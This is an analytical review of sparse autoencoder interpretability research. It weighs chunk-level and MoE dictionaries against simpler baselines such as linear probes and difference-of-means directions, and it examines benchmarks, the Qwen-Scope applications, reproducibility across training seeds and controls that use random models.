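*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes averaging activations across tokens before the dictionary encodes them. The order matters because only a few features can be active on each token. Suppose the limit is one feature, and every token in a ten-token passage gives a score of 3 to a feature for its own word and 1 to a feature for the passage's theme. Encoding each token separately selects ten different word features and never the theme feature. Averaging first gives each word feature a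 score of 0.3 and the theme feature a score of 1, so the dictionary selects the theme feature.

The researchers call a span of 32 to 512 tokens a chunk, and trained three kinds of chunk-level SAE:

- Mean-Chunk reconstructs the chunk's average activation.
- Cross-Chunk predicts the average activation of the neighbouring chunk, which the language model has processed separately. This favours information that the two chunks share.
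- Joint-Chunk does both.

They compared these with two token-level dictionaries, BatchTopK and Temporal. Temporal encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features. All five had 65,536 features and an average L0 of 128, and were trained on the same billion tokens. The language model was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which is dense.

A language model classified 1,000 random features from each dictionary by whether they responded to a concept or just to surface details such as a phrase or punctuation. It classified 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features and 17.2% of the BatchTopK features as responding to a concept.

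The researchers also tested five kinds of reasoning, such as planning and backtracking (revising a choice after an obstacle). For each kind, they selected one feature per dictionary and set its detection threshold so that at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents exceeded it. They then tested the features on passages that kept the reasoning but lacked the usual cue words. Mean-Chunk detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while both token-level dictionaries detected fewer than 5%. On the original passages, which included the cue words, Temporal did best.

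However, the test favours the chunk-level dictionaries. To write the passages with cue words but no reasoning, Wang and colleagues used words that had activated the token-level features. They did not look for similar shortcuts that the chunk-level features might use. They defend this choice by arguing that people searching for reasoning will often want examples without obvious cue words.

Their combined score averages the share of cue-free reasoning that a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages that it correctly rejects. A feature that is never active would score 50%, from 0% on the first and 100% on the second. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, both below that baseline. Three versions of Joint-Chunk did somewhat better than the baseline, scoring between 59% and 64%.

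Part of BatchTopK's poor result came from the pooling rule, which in the main test took the maximum over all tokens in a document. When the researchers averaged its features within 128-token chunks, took the highest chunk score and reset the threshold, BatchTopK rejected 24 percentage points more of the cue-only backtracking passages but detected 31 points fewer of the original ones. One would expect this from a feature that responds mainly to a cue word, because averaging dilutes a single strong activation.

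Mean-Chunk also had the highest steering score. Wang and colleagues tested each feature at five or more steering strengths and kept the best score, on a scale where unchanged text scores 50. Taking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, and they don't report doing the same for random directions. The score is therefore better for comparing the five dictionaries than for showing that any of them steers well.

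All three chunk-level designs could be trained unchanged on an MoE model's residual stream, since every token passes through it. They would be harder to adapt to single experts. If eight of 128 experts are active for each token, an average expert processes only eight tokens of a 128-token chunk, and its dictionary would have to represent the passage from those.

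## Tests of usefulness against simpler methods

Researchers can detect or steer a behaviour without a dictionary by training a linear probe on labelled examples, prompting the model, or fine-tuning it. A feature is therefore useful for a task only if it does better than the best simpler method that uses the same data. Almost any feature looks good when compared with a weak method, or with one that gets fewer labelled examples or only part of the text.

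One of the cheapest alternatives is a difference of means. The researcher averages the activations on texts with the property and on texts without it, and subtracts:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

The dot product $w \cdot h$ then scores a new activation $h$, and adding a multiple of $w$ to the activation steers the model. Anyone who has picked a feature by the contrastive method already has the texts needed to compute $w$.

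A dictionary computes its features from the activation, so it can't add information that the activation lacks. It might still help a classifier when labelled examples are scarce or misleading. If one feature tracks the property being classified, a classifier restricted to a few features is less likely to learn patterns that hold only in the training examples. Several of the main comparisons of 2025 tested this idea, and none of them used an MoE model.

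### Classifiers built on features

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran two dense models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the texts and encoded the last token's activation with public sparse autoencoders. For each task, they selected the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods trained directly on the activation, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They scored every classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

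With this many tasks and dictionaries, some feature classifier would win on some test sets by luck. To account for this, the researchers chose methods without using the test data. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with the feature classifiers among the options and once without. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while a feature classifier scores 0.91 and 0.87. The researchers would pick the feature classifier, so including it among the options would lower the recorded test score by 0.02.

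With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the rule picked a feature classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or mislabeling up to half of the training examples. Features did not raise the average score under any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, feature classifiers often did worse than logistic regression.

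One of those tasks is to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on the English test texts but only 0.64 on French translations of them. The feature was active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one, but its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't include this difference.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the same idea on a safety problem in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Classifiers using SAE features did worse than linear probes, which were nearly perfect and so left little room for improvement. The team had expected classifiers using a few interpretable features to rely less on spurious cues, but became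 less confident in that argument. It also made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

### Advantages that better baselines removed

Earlier, in 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported that feature classifiers did slightly better than their baselines on one dataset. Their classifiers used each feature's highest strength across all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token, and features beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. When they used the highest strength across all tokens instead, that share rose to 19.6%.

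But the baselines still read only the last token. The researchers therefore built a probe that reads all of them:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. Training adjusts $q$, which sets each token's weight, and $v$, which determines what the probe reads from it. Adding this probe to the baselines reduced the features' share of wins to 8.7%. The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, although the paper describes a sample of 60. More than half of the features' apparent advantage had come from reading more tokens.

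Features also helped expose a faulty dataset, but an ordinary logistic regression pointed to the same fault. One feature separated human text from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82 but was active mainly on full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. When the researchers ran their logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most to punctuation.

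Another feature drew attention to mislabelled sentences in a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Three language models, voting by majority, judged 25% of the labels wrong. On those sentences, the feature was right much more often than logistic regression. However, both had about the same overall accuracy on the corrected labels, so the feature must have done worse on the other 75%. Logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had looked hard for a strong baseline.

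Better-tuned feature classifiers might still beat simpler methods. In one study, classifiers that used every feature in the dictionary and read several tokens beat single-token baselines on safety-related tasks, but the baselines weren't given the extra tokens.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering models. It tested two layers each of the dense models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of dictionary features, so each had a feature that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote texts containing each concept. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples, some of which used a related word in a different sense.

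For steering, a language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
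| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Features chosen by their descriptions detected concepts poorly, but features chosen using the training examples did nearly as well as the best methods. The dictionaries therefore usually contained a suitable feature, but choosing by description selected a different one. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to Neuronpedia's descriptions, which tend to cover single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. However, a classifier that only counts words did almost as well as the features chosen using the training examples. The concepts can evidently be detected from the vocabulary of the synthetic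 texts, so an AUC of 0.917 is not impressive here.

The steering scores are also low in absolute terms. Nonzero scores are at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5% of the responses steered with features scored above zero, compared with at least 44% for prompting. Choosing the feature with training examples didn't improve steering, which fits the earlier finding that features good at detecting a concept are often poor at producing it. The gap was even larger for linear probes, which detected concepts very well but steered worse than features did.

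*Steering LLMs?*, a May 2026 rebuttal by Jørgensen and Hansen, attributes much of the poor steering result to the descriptions. They replaced the descriptions with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For each tag and feature, they measured how well the share of tokens on which the feature was active predicted the tag. They discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept the 50 best pairs. When they steered Gemma-2-9B with these features, the scores for several forums were about as high as LoRA's in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

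The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it sounds. LoRA's score comes from AxBench's concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the old descriptions, so the tags are probably easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Keeping the 50 best pairs also favors the dictionary by selecting concepts it does well on, whereas a user normally starts with a concept and needs a feature for it.

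*Steering LLMs?* also claims to differ from AxBench by choosing a separate steering strength for each feature, but Wu and colleagues say they chose a separate strength for each concept. The improvement more likely came from the new labels. The rebuttal is therefore good evidence that AxBench underestimated what the dictionaries contain, but it doesn't overturn the conclusion that prompting steers better.

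### Does better reconstruction bring better practical scores?

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs on the dense models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and scored them on eight measures. In one of the practical measures, a classifier has to predict people's professions, but its training data lets it use gender as a shortcut. The researchers set a few gender-related features, typically 20, to zero and measured how much the classifier's accuracy on professions improved. Accuracy improves little if the dictionary spreads gender over hundreds of features or mixes it with profession.

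Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five of the eight measures at typical L0 values, even though they reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs. (Their training requires each nested subset of features to reconstruct the activation on its own, which discourages the splitting of broad features.) Karvonen and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction doesn't reliably bring practical gains.

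Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs, including Matryoshka, on their own tasks and found a slight but not statistically significant improvement in newer designs. This is compatible with the SAEBench result because SAEBench focuses on classifiers that use a single feature, and a design that gathers a concept into one feature helps less when the classifier can combine 16 features.

SAEBench mainly ranks dictionaries against each other. It acknowledges that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, which it includes to cover a wide range of criteria. Matryoshka's lead is therefore a reason to prefer it to other dictionaries, but it isn't evidence that Matryoshka would beat a linear probe.

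### Discovering concepts that nobody has listed

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), Peng and colleagues respond to the negative results by arguing that they all concern known concepts, while the recent successes they survey used SAEs to find unknown ones. Researchers specify a concept in advance when they detect or steer it, whereas the goal of discovery is to find the concept. For example, an auditor may want to know what biases a model's decisions without having a list of possible factors, and a medical researcher may want to know which properties of clinical notes predict an outcome. A linear probe needs labels for the concept, so it can't be trained on one that nobody has thought of.

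The distinction is sound, but simpler methods can also be used for discovery. The auditor can train a probe on the decisions themselves and look at the texts on which it scores highest, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with the full stops, or have a language model read two collections of texts and list the differences. A probe blends everything relevant into a single direction. Kantamneni and colleagues see a possible advantage in dictionaries, which can separate it into several features, each with its own description. Testing whether this leads to more real discoveries would require a direct comparison in which each method gets the same texts and someone checks the proposed concepts on new data.

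Such checks are essential because a dictionary contains so many candidate features. If a researcher tests 131,072 features for differences between two collections at the 5% significance level, about 6,550 will pass by chance. Once researchers have confirmed a concept, they can train a probe on new labels, and the probe may well detect the concept better than the feature that revealed it.

RouterInterp, the method for explaining experts in MoE models, uses a feature dictionary for discovery. Its descriptions beat those written without a dictionary, though perhaps only because it showed the explainer more varied examples.

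### What Qwen-Scope's applications were compared with

The Qwen team presents *Qwen-Scope* as a set of practical tools, and its report describes more applications than any other release of MoE dictionaries, but most of the tests used dense models.

| Application | Model | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, two examples | Qwen3, size not given | nothing |
| Toxicity detection | Qwen3-1.7B and 8B (dense) | no other classifier |
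| Redundancy of benchmarks | not named | no other proxy |
| Synthetic safety data | Qwen3-8B (dense) | untargeted synthetic data; real data |
| Fine-tuning against language mixing | five dense models | ordinary fine-tuning; two other remedies |
| Reinforcement learning against repetition | Qwen3-1.7B and 8B (dense), Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | the same training without steered examples |

*Qwen-Scope* gives two examples of steering. In one, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, and suppressing a Chinese-language feature removed the Chinese text. In the other, amplifying a feature for classical Chinese changed the style of a story. Each example is a single output, and the obvious simpler method to compare with steering is an instruction such as "answer only in English". The classical-Chinese feature is number 36,398, so it can't belong to a dictionary with 32,768 features. It must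 come from a dictionary for Qwen3-8B or from the wide dictionary for the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B, but *Qwen-Scope* doesn't specify which.

#### The toxicity rule

For each of 13 languages, the Qwen team used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts to find features that were active on more toxic texts than clean ones. They selected at most ten of these features and classified a new text as toxic if any of them was active on any token. On 1,000 other English texts, half of them toxic, features from the best layer gave an F1 above 0.90 in both models, compared with 0.67 for labeling every text toxic.

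The team stresses that the rule needs no trained classifier, but it does need labelled texts. The same 4,000 texts would be enough to train a linear probe or compute a difference of means. Using only a tenth of them preserved about 99% of the performance, but this doesn't show an advantage over probes, because a probe might also manage with 400 examples. A list of swear words would be another natural baseline. The result shows that the features detect toxicity in this dataset, but not whether they are a good way to detect it.

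Picking the best layer by its test score overstates the rule's performance, but probably only slightly, since the team also found a way to choose the layer from the discovery texts alone, and it usually picked the best layer or one nearly as good. The balanced test matters more because precision falls when positive texts are rare, as it did with the labels for experts. If only 1% of texts were toxic, a rule with precision and recall of 0.90 on the balanced test would be right about only one in twelve of the texts it flagged.

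Features found in English also worked fairly well in Russian and French, and less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. This suggests they respond to more than English swear words, but it cannot be counted as an advantage over a probe until someone tests how well a probe trained on English transfers to other languages.

#### The redundancy proxy

A benchmark is redundant, in the Qwen team's sense, if a small random subset of its questions ranks models in the same order as the full set. Measuring this directly means running many models on every question. The team's proxy needs only one model and its dictionary. If $c_n$ is the average share of the benchmark's active features that $n$ random questions cover, and $|F|$ is the total number of features active on the benchmark, the proxy is

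$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n$$

A benchmark's feature-based redundancy score is high when a few questions already activate most of the features and the benchmark has many questions per feature. Across 17 benchmarks, the score had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the redundancy measured on 26 model checkpoints.

The number of questions could produce part of this correlation. Duplicating every question in a benchmark would double the number of terms in the sum without changing the number of active features, so the proxy would at least double. The measured redundancy would rise too, because a given fraction of the benchmark would contain more questions. The team gives examples where size isn't decisive, such as GSM8K, which is more redundant than MMLU-Redux despite having fewer than half as many questions. But it doesn't report how well the number of questions alone predicts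 redundancy, or whether counting distinct words would work as well as counting features. The uncertainty is also large. Even if the 17 benchmarks were independent, a 95% interval for the correlation would run from roughly 0.6 to 0.95, and several of them are versions of the same benchmark.

The team also compares benchmarks by the features they share. It finds that 63% of the features active on GSM8K are also active on MATH, and infers that a suite containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K. But only 10% of MATH's features are active on GSM8K, so MATH must activate about six times as many features. A benchmark that broad would activate many of the features of almost any smaller benchmark in the same subject.

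#### Synthetic safety data

The Qwen team's experiment in using features to generate safety training data has a better control. The team looked for features with safety-related descriptions that the existing training data never activated. A language model wrote new prompts from those descriptions, and the team kept the prompts that activated the intended features. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 4,000 real and 4,000 synthetic safety examples. Safety accuracy was 77.75%, compared with 72.00% when the synthetic examples had no target features and 71.75% with 8,000 real examples.

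With targeted data, the model wrongly refused 20.5% of harmless requests, down from 36.0% with untargeted data, but harmful requests succeeded 24.0% of the time, up from 20.0%. The gain in average accuracy therefore came entirely from fewer needless refusals. The team discarded prompts that missed their target, so the 99.74% coverage of target features it reports for the targeted data is unsurprising.

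The control shows that targeting helped, but not that the targets had to come from a dictionary. A language model prompted for a long list of unusual safety topics might have produced equally good ones.

#### Language mixing and repetition

Multilingual models occasionally slip into a language the user didn't ask for. To reduce this, the Qwen team added a term to the fine-tuning loss that penalises a language's features when they are unusually strong in text in another language. With the larger of two training sets, this cut the share of Qwen3-1.7B's answers with unwanted Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22%, while the better of two alternatives cut it to 0.53%. On Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 0.96% to 0.66%, only slightly below the 0.70% that both alternatives reached. The advantage on that model was larger for unwanted Korean (0.07% against 0.22%).

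These are serious baselines, which most of the other applications lack. The missing baseline is a penalty on a difference-of-means direction. The team chose features by subtracting their average strength on other languages from their average strength on the target language, so it could have used the same texts to compute such a direction without a dictionary.

The Qwen team reports using an MoE model in only one application, the reinforcement-learning experiment. In this kind of training, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Endless repetition is too rare to appear in most groups, so the model seldom learns to avoid it. The team steered one answer in each group towards repetition to give the model a bad example to learn from. In all three models, including the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B, repetition fell much faster and further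 than in ordinary training.

Effects on other abilities were mixed. The MoE model scored 82.40% on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, compared with 77.64% after ordinary training, but it did slightly worse on three of the other five tests.

The control run had no artificial bad examples. A short script could make some by pasting a paragraph 50 times, or the model could write them when told to repeat itself. The experiment therefore shows that bad examples help an MoE model and that steering can supply them, but not that a dictionary is needed. It is also weak evidence of what the feature means. On Qwen3-8B, the repetition features were also active when the model repeated a question because the user had asked it to. The team first tried steering models towards better answers but gave up because steering couldn't produce correct multi-step reasoning and risked making the text less fluent.

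### Width, and the step from dense to MoE models

None of these applications compares the 128K dictionaries with the 32K ones, and the Qwen team doesn't say which width it used for the MoE model in the repetition experiment. The claim that wider dictionaries capture finer structure in MoE models therefore remains untested in practice. On the dense model Gemma-2-9B, Kantamneni and colleagues found that width made little difference to classifiers, but that dictionaries with a higher L0 produced better classifiers. If the wider Qwen dictionaries detected toxicity better, the first explanation to check would be their L0, which is twice that of the narrower ones.

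Success on a dense Qwen3 model is still some evidence about an MoE model from the same family. Models in the same family are usually trained on similar text, so a property that Qwen3-8B represents clearly is probably also present in Qwen3-30B-A3B's residual stream. But the two models have separately trained dictionaries. The MoE dictionary may split toxicity across more features or absorb part of it into features for particular words, and feature numbers in one dictionary don't match those in the other. Applying the toxicity rule to the MoE model therefore requires finding the features and measuring the errors again.

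Detection should carry over to MoE models more easily than steering. Reading a feature doesn't change the model's computation, but adding a direction to the residual stream can change which experts the later routers select. Experiments on dense models can't reveal this side effect. The repetition experiment suggests that steering can work on an MoE model when the aim is to make its output worse, but it is much weaker evidence that steering can change one behaviour without affecting the rest.

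A linear probe or a difference of means can be applied to an MoE model's residual stream exactly as to a dense model's, so the dense results give no reason to expect sparse features to outperform these methods on MoE models. MoE models also allow another baseline, since a classifier could use the router's list of selected experts as its input without extra computation to obtain it.

The released dictionaries would allow a fairly direct test of whether features come any closer to the performance of simpler methods on an MoE model than on a dense one. Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) and Qwen3-1.7B (dense) both have a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions and dictionaries with 32K features and an L0 of 50. One could run the toxicity rule on both models and compare it with a linear probe and a difference of means trained on the same texts.

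## Repeat runs and random controls

The Qwen team released one dictionary for each layer and width of Qwen3-30B-A3B, so a toxicity test on that model would depend on a single training run. One dictionary can't show whether another run would find the same features, or whether the same procedure would find equally convincing features where there is nothing to find, such as in an untrained model. Researchers have studied both questions almost entirely on dense models.

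### Matching features from two runs

Dictionary training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. A different seed puts the features in a different order, so researchers match them by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The simplest method pairs each feature in run A with the most similar feature in run B. Suppose the similarities are:

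| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

A1 and A2 are both closest to B1, so this method leaves B2 without a partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65, compared with 1.00 for the other pairing. On real dictionaries the two methods mostly agree.

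Studies usually count a pair as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7. Two random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so they practically never match by chance. But features with a similarity of 0.7 are still 46 degrees apart, and only about half of one feature's squared length lies along the other.

### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK dictionaries on the same text in the same order, so that they differed only in their seeds. They called a feature shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,072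 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in an average run still had no match in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so even a large collection of runs might not contain every feature that another run would find.

Features without a match had lower explanation scores on average, but some scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865, but its similarity to its assigned counterpart in the other run was only 0.10. A feature with a good description may therefore not be found by a second run.

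Repeatability also depends on the dictionary's design. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies with high overlap used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty. In their own tests, L1 dictionaries were more stable than TopK ones. More features and a higher L0 both reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. If these trends hold for MoE models, the wide *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries, which also have a higher L0, should be less repeatable than the narrow ones.

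Repeatability also doesn't prove that a feature is right. In the earlier example of absorption, the dictionary whose S feature missed the word "short" had the lower loss, so training would favour that mistake with any seed.

### The choice and amount of training text

One possible cause of instability is text that the language model handles poorly. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FaithfulSAE* by having each model generate text from only a start-of-text marker. They then trained TopK dictionaries on this text and on other collections, using two seeds, and measured the share of features that matched across seeds.

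For Pythia-2.8B, the share was 29% with the model's own text and between 13% and 22% with three collections of instructions and answers, a kind of text the model had not been tuned on. For Pythia-1.4B, however, two of the three collections gave about the same share as the model's own text, roughly 71%. In all five models tested with ordinary web text, at least one of the two web collections gave a higher share than the generated text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 9.1% with generated text and 9.4% and 10.7% with web text. So unfamiliar text can reduce stability, but dictionaries trained on the model's own output are no more stable than those trained on ordinary web text.

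The amount of text has a clearer effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for three dense models on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with dictionaries trained on 500 million. Even the small runs recovered nearly as much of the model's predictive performance as the large ones, and scores for explanations, probing and interventions often didn't improve steadily with more data. The features needed much more data to stabilize. The table shows how many features of the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries matched the 500-million-token version by Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion.

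| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 5 million tokens, encoder and decoder matching gave the same counterpart in the large dictionary for 67% of the BatchTopK dictionary's features, but the average decoder similarity was only 0.45. Most features had therefore begun to resemble their counterparts but did not yet point in the same direction. Loss recovered alone would not have shown this difference.

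Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grows, dictionaries trained on a sample and on the full data converge to the same features. But the proof assumes that there is a single best set of features and that training finds it. The experiments with seeds call these assumptions into question.

The matches in the table may even overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the paper's three examples of matched features, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,384 features in each dictionary, this would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that most directions in one of their dictionaries were still close to their starting values after 10% of training, when reconstruction had nearly stopped improving. Two runs with the same starting weights could therefore match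 partly because neither had moved far from them.

### Different features in the same subspace

A feature can fail to reappear even when both dictionaries represent the same information. Suppose the model uses a plane of activation space, and run A covers it with three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while run B has features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can represent any vector in the plane by combining at most two features. But every feature in A is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in B, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none match.

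Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that much of the instability is of this kind. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and an L0 of 64. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. When they trained on 10 billion tokens instead of one billion, about 8% of features still reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs.

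These unstable features were active on fewer tokens, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing them had much less effect on reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many to offset their lower activity. This is reassuring for describing the model's average behaviour, but less so for finding a rare hazard, which hardly affects averages.

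The unstable features also occupied a smaller part of activation space than the stable ones, and the main directions of that part in one run closely approximated the unstable features in another. An experiment on synthetic data showed that shared subspaces can cause this pattern. Of 100 true directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionary features for the other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but those for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter.

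However, Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that the subspace in GPT-2 has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, or 59 to 65% of the total. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a vector's squared length on average, so only overlap above that level is evidence of shared structure. Some of the excess could be there because all the dictionaries were trained on activations that vary more in some directions than in others. The researchers also say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

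If they are right, the remedy is to make claims about groups of features instead of single ones. They also built more stable dictionaries by pooling the features from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping those most likely to reappear and briefly training the result. Its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary dictionary.

### Dictionaries for models that have learned nothing

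Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained them on three kinds of random model: the model before any training, the trained model with every weight replaced by noise of the same mean and variance, and the trained model with every weight replaced by noise except the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input).

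Descriptions of 100 features per dictionary were scored by fuzzing. For Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random models overlapped, but the gap was wider for the smallest models. In another control, the trained model received a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated. Scores then fell to about chance, which shows that the test can give low scores when features don't track the text.

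The random models pass because their activations still depend on which token they receive. For example, a feature in an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", and a language model can easily describe a feature that responds to one word. The description is correct but reflects the input rather than anything the model has learned. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a greater variety of tokens, while those in the random models still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average explanation score isn't evidence of having found learned features, not that dictionaries for trained models miss them.

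Comparing repeat runs can reveal problems that don't show up in explanation scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a random GPT-2, descriptions could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Each run may have settled on a different selection of tokens, because the dictionaries had only 16,384 features and GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens.

### Dictionaries with random parts

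Another control keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues built three such versions. In the frozen-decoder version, the feature directions keep their random starting values throughout training. In the soft-frozen decoder version, each direction can change but must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder are trained. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160, averaged over three runs.

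| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, best feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how accurately the selected features classify texts, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing transfers feature strengths from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

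The soft-frozen decoder reached an explanation accuracy of 0.88 and the fully trained dictionary reached 0.90, where 0.5 is again chance. The researchers conclude that the controls match trained dictionaries and that the standard measures can't be used to establish that features are meaningful.

"Match" is too strong a word, because across two models and three layers, fully trained dictionaries had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing with one feature in 21 and better causal editing in 20. With only three runs each, a non-significant gap is poor evidence that two methods are equal. But the controls come close enough that a probing accuracy of 0.7 is, by itself, weak evidence that training found the right directions.

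The controls are also less random than their names suggest. Both versions with a frozen decoder have a fully trained encoder, and the encoder decides when a feature is active. Explanation and probing scores depend on exactly that. The soft-frozen decoder can learn part of each direction too. If $r$ is the random starting direction, training can reach

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

for any perpendicular direction $u$ of length one. If $u$ is a property that the model represents, the feature has a similarity of 0.6 with it. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, which cuts the learned part from 0.6 to 0.31, probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. This weakens the objection about the decoder but not the one about the encoder.

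The frozen encoder is the stricter control for claims about meaning. Only about 30% of its features had an explanation score above 0.7, so explanation scores fall when activity depends on random weights. Its probing accuracy of 0.638 is still well above chance. The researchers attribute results like this partly to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of features, a few will correlate with almost any concept.

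One could object that dictionaries represent concepts through groups of features. Korznikov and colleagues respond that people label and steer single features, and that even with five features, the best control came within 3 to 8% of the trained dictionary. But five features are a very small group, so this doesn't settle whether larger groups matter.

### Selecting from thousands of features

A search of a wide dictionary for features that differ between two collections of text turns up some by chance. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.001 instead of the usual 5%, the expected number from 131,072 irrelevant features is

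$$131{,}072 \times 0.001 \approx 131$$

A search through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B covers 6,291,456 features, and about 6,300 of them would pass by chance. If the model also had 20 relevant features and all of them passed, more than 99% of the passing features would still be false positives.

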